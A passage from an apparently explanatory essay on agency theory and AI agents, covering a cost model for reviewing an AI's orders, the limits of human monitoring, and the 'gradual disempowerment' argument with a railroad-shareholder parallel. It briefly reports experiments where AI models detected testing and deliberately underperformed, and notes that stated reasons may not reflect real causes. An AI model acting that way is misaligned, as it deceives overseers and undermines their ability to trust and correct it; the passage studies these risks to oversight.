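*c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*).

This is lowest at *a* = (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*), if that lies between 0 and 1. Suppose reviewing a purchase order costs Harrow $1 and *β* is 1.5.

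| Expected loss from an unreviewed order, before errors spread | Cost per order if Harrow reviews everything | If it reviews nothing | Cheapest mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $1.00 | $0.75 | $0.73, with 78% unreviewed |
| $0.80 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $0.99, with 8% unreviewed |
| $1.20 | $1.00 | $3.00 | $1.00, with none unreviewed |

Harrow loses almost nothing by not reviewing cheap, routine orders. In the second row, not reviewing doubles the cost, even though a single unreviewed order loses Harrow less than a review costs. The model's numbers are illustrative and not based on measurements.

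Another assumption in the model is that a review catches the mistake. But a system's written reasons may not be the real cause of what it did. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models detected that researchers were testing them or deliberately underperformed, so a clean test record is weaker evidence than it seems.

Even an honest record is of little use to an owner who can't judge it. Kolt quotes the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on the basic difficulty of relying on people to monitor systems meant to outperform people. Any barista can see that 3,000 gloves are too many, but few shop owners could tell whether a loan contract was slightly overpriced. An owner could have a second AI system check the first, but it might miss the same problems. Tomašev and colleagues think that for the most consequential tasks, careful monitoring may cost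 so much that a human manager is cheaper.

### Rights without influence

Agency theory generally assumes that the principal can enforce her rights. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, questions whether that ability will last. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, who can leave. If AI systems gradually take over these roles, institutions will have less to lose by ignoring people.

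This could happen without any AI system seizing power. Each company might replace its staff with AI because its competitors had done so. People could keep their votes, property and contracts while these had less and less effect. The usual corrections might also fail, because wealthy companies run by AI could influence the governments meant to restrain them.

The Pennsylvania Railroad's shareholders are a partial parallel. They kept their votes while the managers chose their own successors, and a company that can pay for new investment out of its profits doesn't need its shareholders' money again. But these shareholders lost influence because they were scattered, and somebody can gather scattered votes. Rockefeller gathered enough to remove the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana, and the company accepted the result. Dispersed shareholders can also count on courts to uphold their votes and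 on other capable managers to take over. In the future that Kulveit and his co-authors fear, people might win the vote and find that the courts had also become less responsive to them, and that nobody knew how to run the company without its AI systems.

The railroad's shareholders also went on collecting dividends, so people can lose control without losing income. This is more comforting for shareholders than for people who live on wages. Pensioners are a more hopeful example, because governments go on paying them after they stop working. But today's pensioners have the support of workers who expect to draw pensions themselves, and it is unclear how secure pensions would be if hardly anyone worked.
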